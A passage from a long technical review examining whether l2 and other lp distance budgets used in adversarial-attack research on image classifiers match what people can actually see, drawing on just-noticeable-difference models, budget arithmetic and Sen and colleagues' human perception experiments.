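| 16 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 56 | 4 |

Enlarging a photograph of a fence can thus change it from mostly texture to mostly structure. Changing λ also moves the boundary between texture and structure. At λ = 0.02, stripes three pixels wide would keep about 27 of their 60 levels in the structural image.

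Liu et al.'s model doesn't account for viewing distance, although distance changes what the viewer sees. According to the survey, it also can't use the contrast sensitivity function, a limitation it shares with other pixel-based models.

Mathematicians have continued to work on the split. *Image Decomposition with G-norm Weighted by Total Symmetric Variation* (2025) keeps the total variation of u but measures the leftover layer, v, with a norm designed for rapidly oscillating patterns. It also multiplies v by a weight that is large at the boundaries between regions and small inside them, which addresses the leakage at outlines by penalizing any part of a boundary left in the textural image. But a cleaner textural image would still contain both fences and gravel, which a JND model would have to tell apart.

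### Measuring disorder

Wu's group therefore tried to measure unpredictability directly in several models. Wu, Qi and Shi (2013) compared patches with others nearby, reasoning that irregular areas hide more distortion than regular ones, whose patterns repeat.

The free-energy model, from the same year, predicts each pixel by averaging its 120 neighbours in an 11-by-11 window, giving more weight to those that carry more information about the central pixel. The difference between the prediction and the real value, D, is the model's measure of disorder, and it sets a threshold of 1.125 · D. Wu and colleagues chose the multiplier after viewing tests on four images. Yang's formulas give an ordinary threshold for the predicted picture, and Yang's rule then combines the two thresholds. If a pixel is 20 levels from its prediction and the ordinary threshold is 5, the result is 22.5 + 5 − 1.5 = 26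 levels.

This copes well with stripes, which are easy to predict, but it also explains why the model mistook slight noise on faces for disorder.

In the pattern-masking model, disorder multiplies the effect of contrast. The model again starts with the part of the image it fails to predict. For each pixel, it records which of the eight neighbours are higher and which are lower, then calculates the entropy of these records over a 21-by-21 area. Wu and colleagues call this entropy structural uncertainty. It was 0 for two orderly synthetic pictures and 1.69 and 3.19 for two disorderly ones. At a contrast of 25, their contrast-masking curve gives a threshold of 3.2 levels. Their formula keeps that threshold for the orderly pictures and raises it to about 14 and 34 for the disorderly ones.

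Those multipliers are based on thresholds measured for nine pictures of texture. Twenty viewers set the thresholds by adjusting the noise until they could just sense it, and Wu and colleagues fitted five constants to the results. All nine pictures were highly disorderly, with structural uncertainty between 2.61 and 3.18, so the measurements support a roughly tenfold increase for very disorderly texture. The multiplier of 14 comes from the shape of the fitted curve, and none of the measured textures was near that value.

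The pattern-complexity model of 2017 uses a much simpler measure. In a 3-by-3 patch, it finds the direction in which brightness changes at each pixel, rounds these directions to steps of 12 degrees, and counts how many different ones occur. If the count is n and the strength of the brightness change is C, the threshold from the pattern is:

T_P = log₂(1 + C) · 0.8 · n^2.7 / (n² + 0.01)

The model uses the larger of two thresholds, one from the pattern formula and one from contrast alone. For C = 60, contrast alone gives 8.0 levels. A patch with a single direction, such as part of a clean edge, gets only 4.7 from the pattern formula, so its threshold stays at 8.0. A patch with nine different directions gets 22.1. Two patches with equally strong brightness changes can therefore have thresholds that differ almost threefold, and the model no longer treats a fence like gravel just because the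 fence is busy.

The count is also quick to compute. On a 256-by-384-pixel image, the model took 0.418 seconds, compared with 3.56 seconds for the pattern-masking model. Liu's model was the fastest of the five that Wu and colleagues timed, at 0.406 seconds.

### How viewers ranked the models

In each of three studies, Wu and colleagues had viewers compare their newest model with older ones by rating pairs of pictures with equal noise on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier.

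| New model | Viewers | Pictures | Average lead over Yang's model | Average lead over Liu's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy (2013) | 16 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Pattern masking (2013) | 38 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Pattern complexity (2017) | 49 | 12 | not compared | 0.75 |

(The free-energy study prints an average lead of 0.194 over Liu's model, but its ten listed scores average 0.150.)

In the free-energy study, viewers preferred the new model to Liu's by 0.625 for both the tank on grass and the port. They preferred Liu's for two pictures with prominent faces, by 0.25 for Barbara and 0.313 for Lena. The scores for the other six pictures were between 0.06 and 0.19. With sixteen viewers and the reported spread of scores, each average has a standard error of about 0.2. The results for the tank and the port are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the two for faces could be.

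In 2017, however, viewers preferred Liu's model by 0.33 points for one of the pictures with a face, and with 49 viewers the standard error was only about 0.12. The pattern-complexity model's biggest leads over Liu's, between 1.5 and 1.9 points, were all for pictures with a large irregular area.

None of the three studies compares Liu's model directly with Yang's, but the first two allow an indirect comparison. In both, the new model's average lead over Liu's was smaller than its lead over Yang's, which suggests that splitting the picture did help. In the pattern-masking study, Liu's model came closer to the new one than Yang's did for six of the eight pictures. The two exceptions were a rough sea and an aeroplane in front of a large area of grass, where the new model led Liu's by 1.14 and 1.31 but Yang's by only 0.81 and 0.78. Both pictures contain the kind of texture that the split was supposed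 to handle better. The faint, disorderly detail of grass and waves has little contrast for the texture weight to multiply, so a larger weight doesn't raise the threshold much.

These results warrant some caution because the designers of each new model ran the test and chose the pictures. However, Weisi Lin co-wrote Liu's letter and all three later studies, and Anmin Liu co-wrote the free-energy study, so the designers weren't outsiders trying to discredit a rival's model.

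The survey by Wu and colleagues describes a test that comes closer to showing whether people notice anything at all, because viewers compared noisy pictures with the clean original. Twenty-six people scored five versions of one picture, all with a PSNR of 27.72 decibels, and a lower score meant less visible damage. The version from the pattern-masking model scored 0.34, compared with 1.13 for Chou and Li's model and 1.38 for Yang's. Liu's model wasn't among the five. Yang's model did worse than the one it was meant to improve on, at least for this picture, and some viewers marked down even the best version.

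Compression offers another way to test the thresholds. In the free-energy study, Wu and colleagues moved each pixel toward the average of its block by no more than its threshold, then saved the picture as a JPEG. The files were 13.4% smaller on average at one quality setting and 16.4% smaller at another. Sixteen viewers rated the altered versions slightly better than ordinary JPEGs, by 0.21 and 0.28 points. In a similar test, the pattern-complexity model reduced file size by 14.3%. Because these changes smooth the picture, the results are weak evidence about thresholds for added noise.

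### Softer splits and learned thresholds

Others also split the image into two layers but obtained them differently. *Just distortion threshold estimation on natural images* (2019) describes a method that learns a dictionary of small patterns from blocks of 90 photographs, then rebuilds a new picture from a limited number of those patterns. Whatever the patterns can reproduce becomes the structural layer, and the remainder becomes the non-structural layer. The structural layer gets a threshold from brightness and contrast, and the non-structural layer gets one from contrast and uncertainty. A regular fence should be easier to rebuild this way than gravel, so this method comes closer to separating order from disorder than total variation does.

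Part of the evidence for that model is that it achieved a higher PSNR than three competitors when each was used to guide noise into the same pictures. PSNR measures only the amount of noise, so a model that predicted a threshold of one level everywhere would score very well but be useless for predicting what people can see. The 2019 model also did better when people compared pictures with equal noise, which is more relevant evidence.

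The model in Liu and Allebach's *Near-Threshold Perceptual Distortion Prediction Based on Optimal Structure Classification* gives each area a degree of membership in several classes of local structure, so a loosely woven cloth can be treated as partly edge and partly texture. It also includes contrast sensitivity, which Liu's 2010 model lacks.

Some models go further and drop the separate formulas for each kind of masking. The top-down model of Jiang and colleagues estimates how much detail can be removed from a whole picture before it looks different, so it needs no separate terms for edges and texture, and no weights to balance them. Other models are neural networks trained on people's judgements. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Face Recognition System* (2022) mentions one by Shen and colleagues, which learns how visible the structure is in small patches and infers the thresholds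 from that.

In *Rethinking and Conceptualizing Just Noticeable Difference Estimation by Residual Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue for learned models over conventional ones, which describe each masking effect and then merge the results. They argue that nobody understands human vision well enough to do this accurately. Liu's model has to get several parts of this process right, including λ, the two weights and the rule for combining thresholds. A network can instead learn to predict thresholds directly from the picture.

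Researchers have since given these networks inputs besides the pixels, such as a depth map and the outlines of objects. They have also adapted the networks to composite pictures, in which a pasted-in region has its own lighting and texture and leaves a seam at its border. A learned map still depends on which alterations people judged for the training data. If those were all compression errors, the network has had no examples of what people notice in adversarial perturbations.

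## The argument that a small l2 distance means an invisible change

Most researchers who attack or defend image models never compute a JND map. They set one perturbation budget for every picture and assume that people won't see a change within it. Guo and colleagues, for example, show a photograph of a robin that VGG-19, an image classifier, recognised with 98% confidence until an attack moved the pixel values by up to 4 levels each. They call the change imperceptible. For l2 distance, this reasoning needs three premises:

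1. Below some l2 distance, every change to a picture is invisible.
2. The budgets in use lie below that distance.
3. Of two changes to the same picture, the one with the larger l2 distance is the more visible.

If premises 1 and 2 were both true, every attack within the budget would be invisible. Premise 3 would let researchers use l2 distance or PSNR to rank attacks by visibility.

### A distance too small to see

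The l2 distance is never smaller than the largest single pixel difference, because the square of that difference is one of the terms in the sum. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the relation in both directions for a picture with d values:

l-infinity ≤ l2 ≤ √d · l-infinity

The lowest threshold in Chou and Li's model is 3 grey levels, on flat mid-grey. If the l2 distance is 3 levels or less, no value can change by more than 3, so every pixel stays within its threshold. Small changes can still add up to something visible over a large area, but in an 8-bit file this distance allows at most nine values to change, out of the 150,528 in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Any change to such a file has an l2 distance of at least one level.

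Premise 1 is therefore true, and even Gilmer and colleagues, who severely criticize the lp distances, accept it. But an l2 distance of 3 levels is only 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale, and researchers commonly allow attacks on photographs an l2 distance of up to 3.0 on that scale, 255 times as much.

The safe limit may be somewhat higher than 0.012, but it can't exceed the l2 distance of any change that people do see. By Chou and Li's curve, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on flat mid-grey becomes visible once its values move by more than 3 levels. The patch has 300 values, so its l2 distance at that point is 3 · √300, or about 52 levels, which is 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the curve is right, no limit above 0.2 can be safe, even if much larger changes go unseen elsewhere in the picture. (Measured human thresholds could move this figure in either direction.)

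### What the usual budgets allow

This research mostly uses two image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet contains photographs that researchers usually reduce to 224 by 224 pixels.

The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tests a defence at that budget, and *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses both 0.5 and 1.0. For ImageNet, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compares models trained to resist l2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a defence at l2 budgets from 0.5 to 3.0 and calls that range typical.

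Many ImageNet tests limit the l-infinity distance instead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a limit of 4/255, which was already common years earlier. If all 150,528 values move by the full 4 levels, the l2 distance is 4 · √150,528, or about 1,552 levels. That is 6.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, twice the largest l2 budget above.

An l2 budget of 3.0 is 765 grey levels. An attacker who spreads it evenly over a photograph moves each value by 765 / √150,528, or about 2 levels. One who packs it into a patch of 10 by 10 pixels moves each value there by 765 / √300, or about 44 levels. The same arithmetic for the other budgets gives these changes, in grey levels per value:

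| Picture size | l2 budget | Spread evenly | Packed into 10 by 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 32 by 32 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
| 224 by 224 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 224 by 224 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| 224 by 224 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| 224 by 224 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 44.2 |

Every figure in the last column exceeds 3 levels, so by Chou and Li's curve each of these budgets allows a visible patch on flat mid-grey. A change of 44 levels also exceeds 29.3, the highest threshold their rule can produce. The patch would cover only 0.2% of the photograph. Premise 2 therefore fails, even for the smallest budget in the table.

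Even if no sensible attacker would use up the budget on a bright square, an evenly spread change can be visible too. For example, making the left half of a picture 2 levels brighter and the right half 2 levels darker can create a visible edge down the middle. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this change has an l2 distance of 3.04, and leaving about 3% of the pixels unchanged brings it within a budget of 3.0.

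Within the budget, the attacker can also choose between a few large changes and many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this for the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Attacks with an l1 budget tend to make a few large changes. Shirian and colleagues capped how far any one value could move and ran three attacks against ordinary classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. With caps of 32/255 or lower, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. In one ImageNet test, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

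Attackers can thus fool the model about equally often with perturbations of very different shapes within the same budget. Shirian and colleagues also found that some of the capped perturbations scored better on distances computed from neural networks, but they caution that this doesn't show the perturbations are invisible to people.

Some researchers no longer claim that changes within their budgets are invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes the changes from an attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 as small but visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. For scale, it reports LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, which is 0 for identical pictures. The attack averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing.

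### Equal distance, unequal visibility

Premise 3 holds when the two changes are the same pattern at different strengths. Doubling every pixel's change doubles the l2 distance and makes the pattern easier to see. This is probably why people in the face study noticed more of the altered photographs as the budget rose. But the premise is meant to cover any two changes to a picture, and l2 distance ignores where a change falls.

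Suppose a photograph shows a flat mid-grey sky, where the visibility threshold is 3 levels, above a bank of gravel, where it is 30. Brightening a 10-by-10 patch of gravel by 12 levels gives an l2 distance of 0.82 and stays well under the threshold. Brightening a patch of sky of the same size by 12 levels also gives 0.82, because the sum contains the same 300 squared differences, but the change is four times the threshold there. Brightening the sky patch by only 6 levels reduces the l2 distance to 0.41, but the change is still twice the threshold, so it is more visible than the gravel change despite having a smaller l2 distance.

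A threshold-weighted distance takes account of location by dividing each pixel's change by its estimated visibility threshold. If pixel i changes by δᵢ and has threshold tᵢ, the distance is:

D = √( Σ (δᵢ / tᵢ)² )

How far can D and l2 disagree? Let t_min and t_max be the smallest and largest thresholds in the picture. Replacing every tᵢ with t_max can only make D smaller, and replacing every tᵢ with t_min can only make it larger. In each case the common threshold comes out of the sum, which leaves the l2 distance:

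l2 / t_max ≤ D ≤ l2 / t_min

If two perturbations have the same l2 distance, their values of D can therefore differ by a factor of at most t_max / t_min. They differ by this much when one perturbation changes only pixels with the lowest threshold and the other changes only pixels with the highest. The perturbations of the sky and gravel patches are an example, and their weighted distances differ by a factor of 30 / 3 = 10.

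Under Chou and Li's rule, thresholds range from 3 to 29.3 levels, so the factor can reach 9.8. In a uniformly grey picture, the factor is 1, and l2 and D always rank changes the same way.

The bound also rescues a weak version of premise 3. If one perturbation's l2 distance is more than t_max / t_min times the other's, it must have the larger weighted distance as well. But a factor of 9.8 corresponds to 19.8 decibels of PSNR. A copy at 30 decibels is certain to be worse by the weighted distance only than copies at 49.8 decibels or above. (The weighted distance is itself an imperfect guide to visibility, since it ignores how changes at different pixels combine. Methods that apply the weighting have to deal with this.)

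Noise that covers a whole picture can't reach the limit, but it can come close enough to make a visible difference. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, evenly spread noise was far easier to see than map-guided noise at the same PSNR of 26.84 decibels. An invented example is a picture that is half sky, with a threshold of 3 levels, and half gravel, with a threshold of 30. At that PSNR, evenly spread noise changes the sky by 11.6 levels, almost four times its threshold. Noise in proportion to the thresholds changes the sky by about 1.6 levels and the gravel by about 16, a little over half the threshold in both places. The weighted distances differ by a factor of five, although the l2 distances are equal.

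In another example, from *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) made one copy of a picture by adding a constant to every pixel, and a second by randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel. Both copies have a mean squared error of 400, so the constant was 20 levels. They look drastically different because the first is only brighter, while the second is covered in grain.

Wang and Bovik also describe a way to find such pairs automatically. A program starts from a noisy copy of the original and changes it step by step, keeping the mean squared error fixed. It makes one picture by raising the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and another by lowering it. The two pictures are at the same l2 distance from the original but have very different visual quality, so the failures of l2 don't depend on hand-picked examples.

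### The slightly rotated picture

Wang and Bovik's best-known example is a photograph of Einstein that they altered in eleven ways. Six copies, including ones with added noise, blur and heavy JPEG compression, have mean squared errors between 306 and 313 but clearly differ in quality. Two slightly rotated copies have errors of 577 and 590, and two shifted sideways have errors of 871 and 873, but all four look almost as good as the original.

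When these errors are converted to l2 distances, the rotated copies are nearly 40% further from the original than the noisy copy, and the shifted copies are about 68% further. If premise 3 were true, both changes would be more visible than the noise. The rotated copies have a PSNR of about 20.5 decibels, far below the 30 decibels that researchers have offered as evidence that an attack is subtle.

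Moving an edge produces a large l2 distance because every pixel along the edge changes by its full contrast. For example, a vertical edge of moderate contrast, between levels 97 and 157, might run the whole height of a photograph 224 pixels tall. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels by 60 levels in each of three colours, which gives an l2 distance of 60 · √672, or about 1,555 levels. That is 6.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, about twice a budget of 3.0.

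Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, calls a slight rotation or shift "almost indistinguishable" to people. That depends on how they view the images. Someone who sees the shifted copy alone, or beside the original, will probably miss a shift of one pixel, but someone who flips between the two on the same screen will see the whole picture jump. Wang and Bovik's claim is safer because it concerns loss of quality, not whether a viewer could detect any difference.

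Gilmer and colleagues conclude from such cases that raising the budget doesn't solve the problem. At any given distance from an original, some pictures look obviously different and others take a long time to tell apart from it. A budget large enough to include the one-pixel shift would also include many glaring changes.

### Why researchers keep l2

Users of l2 distance know about most of these failures. Wang and Bovik criticise the mean squared error at length, but they also list good reasons for its popularity. It takes one multiplication and two additions per value, and it is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter it.

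These properties suit attack algorithms, which change a picture in many small steps. When a step takes the perturbation over the budget ε, the algorithm brings it back within the limit by multiplying it by ε divided by its l2 distance. Asking a person at each step whether the change is visible would be far too slow.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, had people guide the search for adversarial images with a gradient-free method. Their program generated up to 20 altered pictures at a time, a participant picked those that looked closest to the original, and the program produced the next batch from them. About ten questions to a participant were enough to find a picture that the model misclassified. An attacker can therefore find adversarial images without a formula for distance, but adversarial training needs far more altered pictures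 than people could judge.

l2 distance is also open to proofs. An attack that fails shows only that this attack failed, whereas a proof can cover every change up to some distance. In randomized smoothing, a common way to get such guarantees, a program adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning label with probability p, no change with an l2 distance below R can alter the result, where:

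R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. In practice, the program estimates p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The radius is an l2 distance because the noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the length of the perturbation matters. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) works on improving such l2 guarantees for ImageNet by training the classifier to handle images that a second network has denoised.

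Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, doubt that anyone could formally define "looks similar" for use in robustness proofs. A neural network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier at the same time, which would make the guarantee worthless.

The defenders' most important argument is that resisting small l2 changes is a minimum requirement. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) admit that lp budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but argue that a model that fails under an lp budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public ranking of defences, likewise calls resistance to small lp changes necessary but not sufficient.

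This defence is sound within its scope, and it doesn't need premise 2 or 3, or even invisible changes. A model that calls a panda a gibbon because of faint but visible grain is still wrong. The defence does need the correct label to stay the same under every change within the budget, which Carlini and colleagues give as the assumption behind the usual definition. Mangal and colleagues use a similar condition in one of their proofs, which requires pictures with different correct labels to be at least twice the budget apart. Whether real budgets meet that condition depends on what people recognise in the pictures, not on whether they notice the changes.

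A minimum requirement also doesn't test many of the changes that people can't see. A model could pass every test at an l2 budget of 3.0 and still fail on them. In a photograph filled with gravel, for example, where the threshold is 30 levels, moving every value up or down at random by 15 would stay well below that threshold, but the l2 distance of the change is 22.8, more than seven times the budget.

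The remaining advantage of a shared budget is that researchers can compare results across papers. But Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the budget. Moving away from the standard l2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places. Scionis and colleagues recommend measuring a model's accuracy over a range of budgets, which keeps the convenience of l2 distance without treating one value as the limit of what people can see.

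### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues object to the convention on different grounds. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within an lp budget, and they doubt that real attackers face such a restriction. For instance, someone who sends advertising as an image to get past a spam filter usually designs the picture from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure an l2 distance. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it anything.

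Borji adds that systems often process millions of pictures without anyone looking at them, so a visible alteration may go unnoticed. The attack on the moon-landing photograph is an exception, since it depends on a user looking at the picture and trusting it.

The two sides are closer than they may seem, and Ian Goodfellow co-authored both the 2018 criticism and the 2019 defence. Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers that claim to improve security. Carlini and colleagues give other reasons to study small changes, such as measuring how far models fall short of human vision, which doesn't depend on whether a real attacker would keep to the budget.

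Klabunde and colleagues note that training a model to resist changes within a larger budget usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that resists tiny pixel changes but misses more unaltered signs on real roads.

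## Experiments on when people notice a perturbation

The case against l2 distance has so far rested on estimated thresholds and a few well-chosen pictures. A more direct test is to show people altered pictures and record when they notice the change. Early on, researchers often relied on their own judgment instead. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), for example, bases its limits of visibility on a handful of sample pictures and sets one of these limits at a maximum change of 100.

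In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used lp distances. Half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that lp distances match human perception well, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether any lp distance matches what people notice.

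### One radius for each picture

They hypothesize that, for some value of p, every picture has a single radius. A typical viewer notices a difference when the lp distance from the original reaches that radius, but not below it. The radius can differ between a picture of a panda and one of a cat, but for any one picture it can't depend on the kind of change.

If this is true of l2, any two changes that a viewer can only just see in the same picture must have the same l2 distance. But that tests only one value of p, and p could be any positive number. To test them all at once, Sen and colleagues used changes that move s of the picture's values by exactly a levels each and leave the others alone. The lp distance of such a change is:

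(s · a^p)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

If a perturbation changes s values by a each, its lp distance is a·s^(1/p). Two perturbations with the same s therefore have equal distances only if they also have the same a, whatever p is. If people need a larger a to notice one of them, no single threshold on an lp distance can predict when people notice both.

### The experiment

Sen and colleagues used three photographs that often appear in adversarial research, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each was 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 values. They altered each photograph in ten ways. Eight were artificial: they raised values below 128 and lowered the rest, all by the same number of levels. These eight changes differed in which values they affected:

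- a single red value, either in the centre pixel or in a random one
- 288 values, which were the red values of 288 scattered pixels, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, red values around the animal's eyes, or all three colours in a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels
- the 30,603 values in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels
- every value in the picture.

The other two came from attacks on the image classifier Inception V3. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had used on their panda image. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up the perturbation in many small steps. Sen and colleagues kept each attack's pattern and varied only its strength.

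Participants started from the original image and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, or the left arrow key to weaken it. They submitted the image when it first looked different. They could go back to the original at any time, and could give up on an artificial change if they saw no difference even at 128 levels.

Each person did 30 such trials and four checks. In the checks, the picture stayed the same until step 20, when it suddenly became very noisy. Sen and colleagues dropped anyone who answered outside steps 18 to 22 on any check, which left 42 of the 68 online workers they had recruited.

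### What people noticed

On the macaw, the median l2 distance at the threshold was about 1,049 for the PGD attack and 4,402 for the change to every value, so people noticed PGD at less than a quarter of the distance. Dividing by √268,203 gives root-mean-square changes of 2.0 and 8.5 levels per value, equivalent to PSNRs of 42.0 and 29.5 decibels. By PSNR, the PGD picture is far less damaged, although both pictures are only just visibly different from the original.

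The likely reason is that the artificial change makes dark values lighter and bright values darker. This mostly lowers the contrast and leaves smooth areas smooth, while PGD adds grain to them. Wang and Bovik's brightened and grainy copies differed in much the same way.

Sen and colleagues used the cat image to test every lp distance at once. Participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median strength of 62 levels, but they noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of only 37. Sen and colleagues had expected this, since people presumably look at the eyes. If the two changes had the same threshold, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

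The table lists the medians from Sen and colleagues' text. The l2 distances for the panda and the cat are derived from the strengths.

| Picture | Change | Levels per changed value | l2 distance in levels | l2 on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | All colours, 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 526 | 2.1 |
| Panda | Red only, 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 | 976 | 3.8 |
| Panda | Central square | 6 | 1,050 | 4.1 |
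| Panda | FGSM attack | 4 | 2,070 | 8.1 |
| Panda | Every value | 9.5 | 4,920 | 19.3 |
| Macaw | PGD attack | 2.0 | 1,049 | 4.1 |
| Macaw | Every value | 8.5 | 4,402 | 17.3 |
| Cat | 8-by-12 rectangle | 35 | 594 | 2.3 |
| Cat | Red only, around the eyes | 37 | 628 | 2.5 |
| Cat | Red only, 288 scattered pixels | 62 | 1,052 | 4.1 |
| Cat | Central square | 12 | 2,099 | 8.2 |

For the panda image, the l2 distance at the threshold varies more than ninefold. People also noticed a change to the central square at 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though changing the whole picture alters almost nine times as many values. This contradicts the hypothesis for every lp distance, because at equal strength the change to the whole picture is always at least as far from the original as the change to the square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square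 stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

These thresholds also provide a check on the usual budgets that doesn't rely on Chou and Li's curve. An attacker with an l2 budget of 3.0 could change the small rectangle on the cat by 45 levels, and the typical participant noticed it at 35, so the budget allows visible changes. But the typical participant noticed the two real attacks in the table only at 4.1 and 8.1, so most participants would have missed either attack at 3.0. The change to Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, one level for every value, is well below the 4 levels at which people noticed the same kind of attack here.

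### Why the l3 distance fitted best

None of the distances exactly matched what people noticed, but some came closer than others. Sen and colleagues put all the distances on a common scale, then measured how much the threshold for each one varied across participants and kinds of change. The threshold varied least for the l3 distance, which cubes the differences instead of squaring them as l2 does.

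The two rectangles on the cat suggest a reason, which is that l2 lets faint changes over a large area add up faster than they do for human viewers. The central square contains 106 times as many values as the small rectangle. If l2 were right, the threshold would fall by a factor of √106, from 35 levels for the small rectangle to 3.4 for the square. It fell only to 12. The l3 distance predicts 7.4 and the l4 distance 10.9. The rule for probability summation in striped patterns also supports a p above 2, since it matches an lp distance with p equal to β, which is between 3.5 and 4.

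Sen and colleagues also tested three measures outside the lp family, and all three failed. These were structural similarity (SSIM); the earth mover's distance, which treats pictures as histograms and measures the work needed to turn one into the other; and the distance between the features that Inception V3 computes just before its output. At the threshold on the macaw image, the median feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD.

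That last failure isn't surprising, since Inception V3 was also the network under attack, and PGD is designed to change what that network computes. A distance based on a different network could still work. In the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one such distance tracked people's judgements better than l2 did.

### The published version

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, analysed the same data without the significance tests. They took the median threshold distance for each kind of change and divided the largest median by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1.

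| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| l3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| l-infinity | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| l2 between network features | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

The l3 distance comes closest for the macaw and the cat, and l-infinity comes closest for the panda. The published version no longer describes l3 as the best approximation, but Sen's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Learning with the Help of a Teacher*, still does.

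The ratios for l2 look devastating, but they come almost entirely from changes to a single value. On the macaw, the largest threshold was 4,402, so a ratio of 95.7 means that the smallest was 46. Only a change to one red value fits that figure. Participants gave up on about half of the single-value trials, and the medians in this table leave those trials out. Counting them would put the median near 128 levels and lower the ratio to about 34. Between PGD and the change to every value, the ratio is only 4.2. SSIM probably suffers from the same problem, because it averages over the whole picture and barely registers a change to one pixel. (The ratio printed for the l1 distance on the macaw, 499,559, seems to be a misprint for 49,559, which is what the thresholds imply.)

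The published version also gives one example where the common l-infinity budget of 8 levels is too small and one where it is too large. Inception V3 began to label the cat a lynx when the small rectangle changed by 20 levels, but people didn't notice the change until it reached 35. Changes between 20 and 35 levels therefore fool the model without people noticing, and a defender who considers only changes of up to 8 levels will miss them. With FGSM on the panda, people noticed the change at 4 levels, so the upper half of the allowed range was visible.

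### From artificial changes to real attacks

A single clear exception refutes a hypothesis about every possible change to every picture, so for that purpose it doesn't matter that there were only three pictures or that most of the changes were artificial.

Sen and colleagues chose which pairs of changes to compare. Ten kinds of change give 45 possible pairs per picture, or 135 in all. After correcting for all 135, the odds of getting the result on the cat's eyes by chance would still be roughly 1 in 800. Imprecise key presses can't explain the macaw result either. Even if people overshot by two steps on one change and stopped two steps short on the other, the thresholds would still be about 3,370 and 1,300. Everyone did the trials in the same order, so practice may have shifted some thresholds, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

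The limitations matter more for estimating how badly l2 ranks real attacks. Of the perturbations tested, only FGSM and PGD were real attacks. The text gives a median threshold for FGSM only on the panda and for PGD only on the macaw. These medians, about 4 and 2 levels per value, can both fit the hypothesis, which allows each picture its own radius. Sen and colleagues show the thresholds for both attacks on the same picture only as box plots and don't test whether they differ. The experiment therefore leaves open whether l2 also fails when comparing only real attacks.

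Participants also watched each change grow from the original image, as the researchers acknowledge, whereas a real viewer may never see the original. Someone who sees only the altered macaw has little reason to suspect that its contrast is slightly low, but may well find the grain odd. Hiding the original would probably raise both thresholds, especially the one for the change to every value.

### Ratings of six attacks

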